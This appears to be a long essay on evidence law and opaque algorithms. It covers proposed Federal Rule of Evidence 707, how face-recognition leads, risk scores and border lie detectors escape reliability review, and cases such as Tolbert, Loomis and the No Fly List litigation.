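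The committee therefore starts out as suspicious of unexplained models as the glass-box camp, but accepts roughly the evidence that computational reliabilists want. Garrett and Rudin would probably say that this concedes too much, because a prosecutor could use an opaque program without showing that no interpretable one would do. Durán and colleagues might object that the presumption is misplaced because it counts against a face matcher that passes demanding tests but not against a readable, worthless formula. The formula would still have to meet the rule's other conditions, however.

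The passage is also unclear about which programs it covers. The committee attributes the problem to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself", which describes a neural network poorly, since training changes its weights and not its instructions. A vendor could truthfully deny that its product programs itself and argue that the passage does not apply.

"Explain" is also ambiguous. It could mean describing how a face-search network turns pictures into numbers and compares them, which any competent engineer can do, or saying why it gave one stranger a higher score than another, which perhaps nobody can. The presumption would affect hardly any commercial software if the first kind of explanation is enough, but it would apply to almost every modern face search if judges require the second.

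The committee also does not define a low error rate. A rate that sounds low for a single comparison can still produce several false matches in a large database, so the judge would have to ask for the error rate of the whole search, including the examiner's choice.

Finally, the note is hard to reconcile with the redraft's exception for proof without an expert. The committee says that convincing validation tests and objective studies might qualify for the exception. But for a process nobody can explain, it describes both validation studies and an expert. Together, these passages suggest that a prosecutor could skip the expert only when the program is explainable, which the committee may not have intended.

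### Is there a problem to solve?

The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Owens said federal defenders were seeing it too. The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707, because it believes the problem has yet to appear in court.

Reported cases give the department some support. Adam Mosher testified about Cybercheck himself, Mark Perlin testified about TrueAllele, and the New York prosecutors in *Reyes* did not plan to mention the face match to the jury. But a shortage of reported cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare, since prosecutors in most jurisdictions don't have to tell the defence that they used AI. Each side also has an interest in the answer, because federal prosecutors would have to meet the new requirements and defenders could invoke them.

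The rule would also apply to civil trials, so groups with no particular interest in policing joined the debate. The American Association for Justice, an organisation of lawyers who mostly represent plaintiffs, wrote *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026). On the business side, Lawyers for Civil Justice urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to examine whether it needed a rule and, if so, how to keep the rule workable for companies as technology changes.

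Some critics wanted a rule but disliked the link to Rule 702. Testimony submitted to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules for the first hearing quoted a comment that the new rule "should be custom-made for its purpose". The commenter thought judges should not have to adapt the vocabulary of human experts to algorithms. The committee feared that separate standards would cause confusion, because the requirements for the same output would depend on whether an expert presented it. It tried to compromise by copying Rule 702's conditions into the new rule and explaining them in a note.

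In October 2026 the law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposed using hearsay law instead. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. Judges generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The committee had already concluded that hearsay law was a poor fit, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

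That objection is not decisive, because hearsay law also has exceptions for statements that are likely to be reliable for other reasons, such as routine business records. A court could exclude AI output by default and admit it only under an exception. Someone would still have to decide what proof of reliability the exception requires, and the requirements might be much like the committee's list of checks.

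### Where the proposal stands

On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed unanimously to keep working on Version Two, but not to publish it yet. Members wanted to hear from technologists and trial lawyers first, and to consider the rule alongside a draft on deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images that look genuine). The amendments that the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) released for comment in August included changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but left out Rule 707.

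The committee scheduled its next meeting for 15 October in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026), and planned a symposium on both AI drafts. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. It cited concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

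Even a revived Rule 707 would take years to come into force. Furman told the May meeting that the deepfake rule could not take effect before December 2028 if the committee published it that summer. On the same timetable, a version of Rule 707 published in summer 2027 would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

A federal rule would not bind state courts, though states often copy federal evidence rules. The Colorado Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence put proposed Rule 707 on its December 2025 agenda (*Agenda*, 2025), while the federal draft was still open for comment. In Frye states, judges can already exclude AI output that lacks general acceptance. Papers prepared for the May 2025 meeting of the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) cite two such rulings, *Puloka* in Washington and *Weber* in New York, neither of which involved ranking suspects.

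### What the redraft would change for a suspect ranking

The redraft would make the biggest difference to a prosecutor who wanted to introduce a face match through a technician or a certificate. In *Lynch*, the Florida drug case, the analyst did not know how many stars the system could award. A witness like that could not satisfy the redraft, so the prosecutor would need an expert or very strong validation studies. If the examiner in the robbery trial testified as an expert, Rule 702 would apply as it does now, and Rule 707 would add nothing.

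A detective also could not simply read the jury a gun-violence score from a police dashboard. Both the score and the trait classifier would face the same objections as under Rule 702.

The notice requirement could help defendants more than the reliability conditions do, because lawyers cannot challenge a tool they have never heard of. It is also strict, since the redraft would make evidence offered without reasonable notice inadmissible. In the Carr brothers' case, by contrast, an Ohio appeals court reversed the exclusion of Cybercheck evidence because the penalty was too severe for a failure to disclose. The requirement would apply to defendants too, and Roth wants an exception for good cause because a defendant may not know before trial that they will need the evidence.

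Several disputes in earlier cases would have come out the same way under Rule 707. Hunter Anderson would still not have received TrueAllele's source code, because an expert presented the results, and the redraft does not require disclosure of code anyway. Mosher testified in person against Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black, whose lawyers did not challenge the program's reliability at trial. A prosecutor who used a ranking only to find the suspect, and did not present it at trial, would owe the defence no notice under the rule.

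## Why do most suspect rankings never face an admissibility test?

Qeyeon Tolbert, who was awaiting trial for a murder in Cleveland, Ohio, asked for a Daubert hearing on the face search that had led detectives to his home. The trial judge did not hold one. The Court of Appeals of Ohio explained in a footnote in *State v. Tolbert* (2025) that prosecutors did not intend to tell the jury about the search, so there was no expert evidence to admit or exclude.

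Police usually use a suspect ranking to get a name, long before a jury hears any evidence. The case can then end in a prison sentence without any judge asking whether the tool is reliable.

### From the officer's screen to the sentence

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 1101(d), the rules of evidence, except those on privilege, do not apply to grand jury proceedings, applications for arrest and search warrants, preliminary hearings, bail decisions or sentencing. They also do not apply when a judge decides factual questions that determine whether evidence is admissible, so a federal judge need not apply Rule 702 even at a hearing on whether to suppress evidence. Many states have similar exceptions.

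| Stage | The question at that stage | Why there is no Frye or Daubert hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Is this name worth following up? | An officer decides alone |
| Line-up | Does the witness recognise anyone? | The witness reports a memory, not an expert opinion |
| Warrant | Is there probable cause? | Rule 1101(d) |
| Arrest | Is there probable cause? | An officer decides, or a judge issues a warrant under Rule 1101(d) |
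| Detention | Is there probable cause, and might the defendant flee or harm someone? | Rule 1101(d) |
| Plea | Is the plea voluntary, and do the facts support it? | There is no trial |
| Sentence | What punishment is appropriate? | Rule 1101(d) |

The line-up most affects what a jury later hears, because it turns a computer's suggestion into a person's testimony. Judges can exclude an identification if police used an unnecessarily suggestive procedure and the result is unreliable. But an array of six similar photographs can look fair even if a program picked one of them as a lookalike. In a brief for Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, the civil liberties group ACLU (2024) argued that an identification resting only on a face search is inherently suggestive.

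Most cases then end without a trial. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), which is unrelated to the Frye test, the Supreme Court said that guilty pleas accounted for 97 per cent of federal convictions and 94 per cent of state ones. In the US Sentencing Commission's recent figures, the federal share is still about 97 per cent. The Pew Research Center found that about 2 per cent of all federal defendants, including those whose cases were dismissed, went to trial in the 2022 fiscal year.

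A defendant who pleads guilty normally gives up the chance to challenge the evidence. Hunter Anderson kept the right to appeal over TrueAllele, but in federal court a defendant can do that only if both the judge and the prosecution agree. A defendant may also have to decide whether to plead guilty without knowing about the tool. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to hand over impeachment evidence (material that would discredit a witness) before a plea. If their case rests on an eyewitness, prosecutors could argue that evidence of a face search's flaws is impeachment evidence.

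### What probable cause asks of an unproven source

Police need probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. The leading case on what that requires began in 1978, when police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing Lance and Sue Gates of dealing drugs. The writer predicted that Sue would drive to Florida and leave the car to be loaded with drugs, and that Lance would fly down a few days later to drive it back. Police confirmed that Lance flew to Florida, met Sue at a motel and started the drive north. A judge issued a warrant, and officers found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

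Before *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police had to show both how an informant knew something and why the informant was credible. Nobody could show either for an unsigned letter. In *Gates*, the Supreme Court replaced those separate requirements with a judgement about all the circumstances together. A judge deciding whether to issue a search warrant asks whether there is a "fair probability" of finding evidence in a particular place, and strong support on one point can make up for weakness on another.

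A classifier with no known error rate can therefore contribute to probable cause, provided that police confirm enough of what it suggests. But some kinds of confirmation add little support. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found a young man in a plaid shirt there, searched him and found a gun. The Supreme Court held the search unlawful, because an accurate description of someone's appearance did not show that the caller knew about any crime. A detective who checks a face match by comparing the two photographs again has a similar problem, because the software selected the match for that resemblance.

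*Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a drug dog called Aldo, is the closest the Supreme Court has come to ruling on an opaque detector. An officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired number plate and saw that he was shaking and had an open can of beer. After Harris refused a search, Aldo sniffed the truck and alerted at the driver's door handle. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found 200 pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, the same officer stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same door, and the officer found nothing of interest.

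Florida's supreme court held that prosecutors had to produce the dog's field records, including how often it had alerted when there were no drugs. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because it thought field records could mislead. A dog that seems to be wrong may have smelled drugs that were recently removed, and when a dog misses drugs, police usually don't search, so they don't find out. Controlled tests are better because the testers know where the drugs are. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after such tests, a judge may presume that its alert gives probable cause.

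The defendant must have a chance to rebut that presumption. A lawyer can cross-examine the officer, call an expert, or argue that the dog's tests were too easy or that its handler gave it cues. In *Harris*, the Court rejected a fixed list of required records but allowed a hearing on reliability.

### Is a match like a dog's alert?

A dog is about as opaque as a detector can be, because nobody can inspect its reasoning and its handler cannot explain why it alerted to one car and not another. Police could fairly argue that if certification is enough for Aldo, good results in NIST testing should be enough for a face-search program, whose accuracy has been measured on far more trials than any dog's.

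The argument works best when police use a tool the way they use a dog. Suppose a dog alerts to 90 per cent of cars that contain drugs and 5 per cent of those that do not. If an officer runs it only past cars that already look suspicious, and one in ten contains drugs, 1,000 sniffs will produce 90 correct alerts and 45 false ones, so two-thirds of the alerts will be right. If the same dog sniffed a million parked cars, and one in a thousand contained drugs, it would give 900 correct alerts and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent would be right. Aldo sniffed one truck, whose driver was already behaving oddly, but a search of millions of faces is more like sniffing the million parked cars.

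Certification is also closer to the actual task than NIST's tests are. A good certification test has a particular dog search for real drugs under a handler's direction. NIST's tests leave out the officer who crops the picture and the examiner who picks a candidate. A police department could come closer to *Harris* by giving its own examiners old surveillance stills of known people, including some who aren't in the database, and publishing how often the examiners named the wrong person.

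Police can check an alert within minutes by searching the car. An arrest doesn't test a face match, because even a wrongly matched suspect still looks like the person in the image. Checking the match may depend on an alibi that nobody examines for months.

The Supreme Court's reasons for discounting field records of drug dogs also apply less well to face searches. A dog that alerts where there are no drugs may still have correctly detected a lingering smell, but a face search that returns someone who was in another state during the crime has returned the wrong person. Records of what happened to each lead would therefore help a judge, although they would miss innocent people who pleaded guilty and offenders the search failed to return.

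The comparison with dogs and informants is weakest for scores that rank people. A dog or an informant supplies a fact, such as a smell or a planned journey, and a human decides whether that fact suggests a crime. Rich, in *Machine learning, automated suspicion algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, points out that an algorithm designed to generate suspicion takes over part of that decision by indicating when police should infer criminality from known facts. He treats its output as one part of the total circumstances. Ferguson (2012), in *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion*, notes that judges have long weighed similar probabilities when they rule on tips, "high crime areas" and profiles of drug couriers, so predictive tools partly fit an existing tradition. But neither a profile nor a score is direct evidence that drugs are in a particular car now, as a dog's alert is.

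### The Cleveland warrant

On 14 February 2024, street cameras in Cleveland recorded a man in a dark Adidas tracksuit following another man and shooting him twice. The victim walked away, and paramedics found him dead at home the next day. The gunman had run back towards a block of flats at 403 East 152nd Street. Six days after the shooting, detectives watching a live camera saw a man who resembled the gunman in build, hairstyle, walk and clothes leave that area and go to a shop.

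Detectives sent stills from the shop's video to a regional fusion centre, an office where police agencies share intelligence. Its staff searched for the face with Clearview AI. According to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the search returned at least eight candidate photographs, and the centre called Tolbert a "likely match" in an email. He was on parole, and detectives learned that his address was Apartment 1 at 403 East 152nd Street.

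Detective Michael Legg then applied for a warrant to search the flat. He swore that police had "received an identification" through the fusion centre. He did not mention face recognition, the other candidates or the warning on the results that they were investigative leads police must verify independently. A judge signed the warrant the same day. Officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit.

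The warning may have encouraged the omission. It told investigators to verify the result, but also not to share the document outside their agency or use the results in "any court filing". A detective who followed it exactly could not have told the judge where the name came from.

In January 2025 the trial judge suppressed all the evidence from the flat, comparing the fusion centre to an anonymous informant whose information was "admittedly unreliable". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that police had not identified Tolbert without the software's help. Law360's *Court Won't Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence* (2025) reports that in February an appeals court refused to order the judge to set out findings of fact. In September the Court of Appeals reversed the suppression because the judge had not set out those findings.

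It sent the case back with two sets of questions. One set came from *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), which lets a defendant challenge the truth of a warrant application. The judge had to decide whether Legg had made a false statement, which can include an omission, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. If so, the judge had to remove the false part and decide whether the rest still gave probable cause.

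The other questions came from an Ohio case, *State v. Castagnola* (2015), in which a detective had presented a guess about a suspect's online search as fact. An officer may draw ordinary inferences in a warrant application, but must disclose the basis of any significant one so that the judge can test it. An inference is more likely to be significant if it bears directly on probable cause and if the reasoning behind it is complex. Inferring that two photos show the same man because a neural network rated the faces as similar seems to meet both conditions.

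The trial judge suppressed the evidence again, and the state appealed again. That appeal was pending in April 2026, when the ACLU and three other groups filed their brief. The judge reasoned in part that a warrant application is a "court filing" of the kind the disclaimer ruled out. This reason is weak because a printed disclaimer cannot limit what a judge may consider, and judges regularly issue warrants on evidence that a jury could never hear. The ACLU's main argument was that the word "identification" was false, because the centre had offered only a tentative lead.

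Prosecutors can reasonably argue that the application contained other evidence besides that word. It also described a man resembling the gunman going in and out of 403 East 152nd Street on the day police sought the warrant. Tolbert's lawyers argued that cameras showed the suspect using a different building on the night of the shooting. The application did not include the fact that the front door opened directly into Apartment 1, which appeared in a later police report.

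Even a perfect face search could have shown only that the man buying groceries was Tolbert, because the still came from the shop, not the shooting. Identifying him as the gunman depended on how well detectives had judged his build, hair, clothes and walk.

### How leads became arrests

The ACLU's brief counted at least 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on a mistaken face search. Wessler (2024) had counted seven two years earlier in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*. The increase may partly reflect better reporting, and nobody can calculate an error rate from the count without knowing how many searches police run. But the cases show how a search result can become the main reason for an arrest, even though police policies call it a lead.

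In several cases, police used a line-up to get from a face-search match to an arrest. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop. A face search had produced his old driving-licence photograph, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him from a line-up. In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face search and a victim's identification, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Wessler argues that such follow-up steps can make matters worse because they give police more confidence without adding independent evidence.

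In other cases detectives went to a judge without telling the whole story, according to the people they arrested. Robert Dillon lives in Fort Myers, on the far side of Florida from Jacksonville Beach, where police suspected a man of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the detective left several facts out of the warrant application:

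- the poor quality of the picture used for the search;
- licence-plate records suggesting that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county at the time;
- the implausibility of someone from Fort Myers being a "regular" at that restaurant;
- physical features that differed from the suspect's.

Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail after a face search linked her to bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. US Marshals arrested her in July 2025. She says she had never been to North Dakota. Lipps is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, alleging that investigators pursued her despite evidence that she was in Tennessee at the time (Agraz, 2026, *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match*). A North Carolina man spent three months in jail after a false match by the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida. He lost his job, his home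 and custody of his children, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. People jailed after a false match have a strong incentive to plead guilty if it gets them home sooner.

Sometimes a private business, not the police, runs the search. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger in 2023 after a casino's own system matched his face (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). In such cases, a police department's rules on its own software may have no effect, and a defence lawyer would have to get the records from the business.

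In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith gave the clearest judicial answer so far when he refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a detective. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found good reason to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he settled on Osorio.

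At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true, and the detective denies wrongdoing. Other federal judges need not follow the ruling. It also leaves open how much corroboration is enough, which is the harder question in a case like Tolbert's. The principle is not new to police, since a model policy published by the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) already stated that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause.

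### Searches that the defence never hears about

Robert Williams learned about the software because an officer interrogating him let slip that the computer must have got it wrong, and Tolbert learned because the prosecutor eventually disclosed the search. Defendants can't rely on either happening. The ACLU's brief cites a Washington Post investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations involving face recognition, from police in 15 states, and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software.

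Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how police can leave a software search out of a case file without lying. The software produces a name, and police then find a car or stolen property, or obtain a confession. The file given to the defence contains this later evidence and perhaps a sentence saying that detectives "identified" the suspect. The defence lawyer has no reason to ask how, and so cannot challenge probable cause or demand the software's list of candidates.

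Prosecutors may reply that evidence such as a stolen watch in the suspect's house is often convincing proof of guilt, wherever the lead came from. But finding the watch does not show that the search was lawful.

### Why a risk score rarely reaches a jury

A prosecutor would gain little from offering a risk score at trial. Rule 404 generally bars using evidence of a person's character to show that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. Telling jurors that a defendant ranks among the 400 people likeliest to be involved in gun violence invites that reasoning. If the score depends on past arrests, it would also expose jurors to a criminal record they might otherwise never hear about. Rule 404 lets prosecutors use past acts for some other purposes, such as proving motive or identity, but a general forecast of violence does not prove any of these.

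Courts have made a similar distinction for drug-courier profiles, lists of traits that agents associate with smugglers. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), agents at Honolulu airport stopped a nervous man who had paid $2,100 in $20 bills for two plane tickets, had flown to Miami for only 48 hours, and had checked no luggage. The Supreme Court held that these facts justified a brief stop, which requires less than probable cause. At trial, though, federal appeals courts have generally refused to let prosecutors argue that a defendant is guilty because he fits a profile, which many innocent people also fit.

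The rule that protects defendants from a score at trial therefore also makes a Frye or Daubert test of that score less likely. Police can use the score to decide whom to watch, and prosecutors can leave it out of their case. Prosecutors who offered it would also give the defence a reason to ask for the formula and the validation studies.

### A secret score at sentencing

The ban on character reasoning no longer applies after a verdict or plea, because a sentencing judge may consider what the defendant is likely to do next. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and using a car without its owner's consent. A report to the sentencing judge included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and imposed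 six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed because he could see the scores and check the answers and criminal records that went into them, and because earlier studies had found the tool reasonably accurate. The court added that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must have other reasons that support the sentence.

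The court also required written warnings with every COMPAS score. According to Cen and colleagues, judges must be told that the method is proprietary, that the scores rest on data about groups, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that it needs regular readjustment as populations change. The warning about validation is hard to reconcile with the court's reliance on earlier studies, which had tested the tool on other populations.

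Checking the inputs is useful, but it does not reveal how the tool weighs them. Loomis could confirm the number of his arrests but not learn how much each one counted, like a suspect who sees the three facts behind the invented burglary tool but not their weights. Cen and colleagues add that a defendant who sees only his own inputs and score cannot tell whether the result reflects something about him, a pattern in his group, or a tool built for a different population. A judge who reads the warning that a score may be unreliable still does not know whether to treat "high" as medium or to ignore it.

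At Loomis's sentencing, the state only had to tell the judge that nobody had checked whether COMPAS worked on people like him, whereas Daubert would have required the state to show that it did.

### Reliability hearings before trial

In *The Automated Fourth Amendment* (2024), law professor Maneka Sinha argues that courts should consider reliability earlier. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and she proposes a framework under which judges deciding whether a search or an arrest was reasonable would have to assess whether the technology behind it is reliable. A judge could ask many of the same questions as under Daubert, such as how the tool performed in independent tests and whether police used it within the limits of those tests.

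A judge could ask these questions at two points. The first is the warrant application, when the answers could prevent a wrongful arrest. But only the police are present, so nobody would point out a weak study or a missing candidate list. The second is a suppression hearing, where the defence can call an expert, though by then police have already searched the home or jailed the suspect.

Delay is the most obvious objection to a full hearing before a warrant. The judge in the Cleveland case signed within a day, while the hearing on TrueAllele in *Anderson* took two days and the one on STRmix in *Caneiro* took twelve. A murderer might destroy a gun or leave the country in that time. This is a good reason not to hold a Daubert hearing for every warrant, but Legg could still have informed the judge with one short statement, "a face search returned eight candidates." Courts could also review a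 particular version of a program once and reuse the finding, much as a dog's certification covers many alerts.

Opponents can also point out that probable cause is a lower standard. In *Tolbert*, the Court of Appeals quoted an old phrase defining it as "less than evidence which would justify condemnation". Judges accept tips from people whose reliability nobody has tested, and requiring a validation study for software but not for an anonymous caller could lead police to rely on callers instead. *Harris* supports the opponents' position too, because the Supreme Court refused to require any particular record.

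Courts have declined to turn probable cause into a percentage, but even under this lower standard, a judge asking for a "fair probability" ought to know whether a tool's leads are right one time in two or one time in fifty. *Harris* also assumed that the defendant would be able to contest the dog's reliability. If police disclosed that they had run a face search, a defense lawyer could ask for the same opportunity under current law.

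Suppression may also do little to discourage the use of bad software. Under *United States v. Leon* (1984), federal courts usually admit evidence when officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later proves defective. A court might therefore admit the evidence if a detective told the judge everything about an unreliable tool, but suppress it if the detective recklessly hid the tool's use.

People like Lipps and Osorio have nothing to suppress, because police found no evidence against them. Sinha accepts that changing the law of criminal evidence cannot help when a search or arrest never leads to a prosecution, and recommends separate policy measures for those cases. For now, the main remedy for people in this position is a civil lawsuit. If one reaches trial and the plaintiff wants an expert to tell the jury how often face searches are wrong, the expert's testimony will have to satisfy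 Daubert.

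## What checks a classifier that flags travellers at the border?

Frye and Daubert apply when someone offers evidence to a court, and border agencies can usually act without going to court. A traveller whom border officers pull aside, or whose visa application fails, may never be charged or tried and may never learn which program flagged them. Angela Lipps, who spent nearly six months in jail after a false face match, could at least sue over the arrest.

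### Tools that officers already use

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) screens people and goods entering the country with its Automated Targeting System, which combines airline bookings, passport details, past crossings and watchlists. For cargo, the system adds up weighted rules to produce a risk score. CBP has said that it does not score passengers this way, but looks for matches with watchlists and with patterns that analysts have drawn from earlier cases. An officer decides what to do about a match. The matching is still a kind of suspect ranking, because it picks out some travellers for a second look.

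There is little public evidence of how accurate the system is. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that CBP's checks before departure had stopped about 22,000 high-risk air travellers in one year. CBP itself considered these travellers high-risk, so the figure doesn't measure how many of them really were. The office also found that CBP had not fully evaluated whether these programmes worked.

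Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which mostly works away from the border, uses face recognition in the street. An agent points a phone at someone, and an app called Mobile Fortify searches government photographs, including CBP's pictures of arriving travellers. The Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory, published in January 2026, listed the Japanese company NEC as the vendor. NEC's programs have done very well in NIST's tests, but a hurried phone picture of someone turning away is harder to match than a visa photograph.

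Police departments usually tell officers that a match is only a lead, but ICE appears to give it much more weight. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that ICE's facial recognition app had returned two different wrong names for one detained woman. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows why a match should not outweigh documents. Fingerprints would be a better check because they do not depend on the resemblance that produced the match.

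### Automated lie detectors

Other developers have tried to automate the judgement an officer makes when a traveller seems nervous. Their products descend from the blood-pressure test that the court rejected in *Frye*, but use cameras and microphones instead of a cuff. The evidence for the three best-known products comes from trials and marketing, not from routine use at a border.

| Tool | What it analyses | Border use reported | Accuracy claimed | Evidence |
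|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVATAR | Voice, posture and face | Trials | 60 to 70 per cent, and about 85 per cent for a later commercial version | No independent replication by 2020 |
| iBorderCtrl | Facial movements | Trials on volunteers | Up to about 80 per cent for the underlying software | Small studies by its developers |
| AC Global Risk | Voice | A sales pitch | Above 97 per cent | None published |

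The Department of Homeland Security helped fund AVATAR, a kiosk from the University of Arizona that interviews travellers and looks for signs of deception. The Intercept reported that volunteers tested it at the Mexican border in 2012. The researchers later founded a company, Discern Science, to sell a similar kiosk, which they said could correctly classify about 85 per cent of liars and truth tellers. If that is right and one traveller in 100 lies about something important, about 95 of every 100 people the kiosk flags would be telling the truth.

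MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) reported that Judee Burgoon, one of the company's researchers, said such systems "cannot directly measure deceit" and called anyone who claimed to have a straight-out lie detector a charlatan. But it also reported that the company's website said its algorithms had been "scientifically proven" to detect deception better than any alternative.

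The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, whose organisers tried it on volunteers at borders in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. Its lie detector came from Silent Talker, software developed in Manchester that tracks about 40 features, such as blink rate and head angle. The program learns which combinations of movements distinguish liars from truth tellers in its training videos. In early tests on films of people answering questions about a staged theft, the software was never more than 80 per cent accurate, and it failed completely if someone wore glasses. For a 2018 paper, the developers trained it on 32 people, about two-thirds of them men and none of them Black or Hispanic.

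Jim O'Shea, one of the developers, told the magazine that they had no working psychological model of deception and did not need one, because the AI would find the patterns. Good test results might justify that attitude, but only if the tests involved people like those at a real border. A volunteer who lies about a pretend theft has nothing to lose, while an honest asylum seeker may be terrified. The European Commission first promoted iBorderCtrl as a "success story" and later described it as a research project. The EU AI Act classes such detectors at borders as high-risk but does not ban them.

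AC Global Risk, a Californian start-up, offered to assess refugees and visa applicants by telephone. Each person would answer yes-or-no questions for about ten minutes, and the software would assign them one of four risk levels based on the sound of their voice. The company's chief executive claimed it was more than 97 per cent accurate. The company published no studies and did not answer The Intercept's questions about what it measured. Björn Schuller, who specialises in analysing emotion from speech, said nobody could detect lies from the voice with more than about 70 per cent accuracy, roughly what an average person manages.

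It is also unclear what the 97 per cent refers to. A tester can find out whether a volunteer lied about a theft, but nobody has a list of people whose true risk is "average" or "potential" to check the tool's answers against. The Intercept reported only a proposal for refugee screening, though it said the company advertised contracts with US special forces in Afghanistan and with Uganda's wildlife authority.

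### Why officers seldom have to defend a flag

The Fourth Amendment protects travellers much less at the border than it protects people at home. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Ramsey* (1977) that border searches are reasonable simply because they happen at the border. In *United States v. Flores-Montano* (2004) it let officers take apart a car's fuel tank without any suspicion. An officer who opens a suitcase because a program flagged its owner could therefore have legally picked the suitcase at random. If the officer finds drugs inside, prosecutors will offer the drugs as evidence, and proving that the program is worthless will not help the defence.

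Officers need some justification for more intrusive steps. In *United States v. Montoya de Hernandez* (1985), the Court required reasonable suspicion before officers could detain a traveller they thought was carrying drugs inside her body. Federal appeals courts disagree about when officers need reasonable suspicion to search a phone in depth. Where it is required, a lawyer could argue that a flag from an untested program adds nothing to the officer's suspicion. But reasonable suspicion is an even lower standard than probable cause, and officers can usually point to other facts, such as nervousness or an odd itinerary.

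Immigration courts are a second gap. They belong to the Justice Department, not the judiciary, and the Federal Rules of Evidence do not bind them. An immigration judge generally admits relevant evidence if its use is fundamentally fair. A lawyer can still argue that a face match is unreliable and deserves no weight, but the government does not first have to satisfy Rule 702. Many people in these courts have no lawyer, because the government does not have to provide one. Under *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), immigration judges can usually admit evidence that officers obtained through an unlawful arrest, though the Supreme Court left open an exception for egregious violations.

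Secrecy makes it harder to check the classifier. A traveller can ask CBP for the booking data it holds, but CBP exempts its risk assessments from disclosure under the Privacy Act. In a lawsuit, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which can keep certain information from the person suing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* (2016) explains. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a smuggler who knew the patterns could avoid them, but it also leaves outsiders no way to discover that a pattern is useless.

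### The No Fly List and its predictions

Ten people whom airlines had turned away sued the US government in 2010 over the No Fly List, which bars people from flights to, from, within or over the United States. Their case directly raised the question of error rates. Federal agencies nominate names for the list, and a centre run by the FBI accepts a name if it finds reasonable suspicion that the person poses a terrorist threat. Like an opaque classifier, the list flags people for what they might do, and nobody outside government can inspect how, although analysts rather than software choose the names.

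At first the government would not confirm who was on the list. Judge Anna Brown held in 2014 that this violated due process, and the government then created a procedure for telling people their status and some of the reasons for it. It told several of the plaintiffs that they were not on the list. Others who were on it went on to challenge the predictions themselves.

The plaintiffs' main expert on terrorism was Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer. In his *Declaration of Marc Sageman in Opposition to Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2015), he said that nobody inside or outside government had a model that could reliably predict who would commit terrorism. He had compared more than 300 people who carried out political violence in France and England with similar suspects who never became violent. Only behaviour in the last day or two before the violence,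 such as acquiring explosives, reliably distinguished the two groups. He knew of no other government work that had used such a control group, and without a control group the government could not know how many harmless people shared its warning signs.

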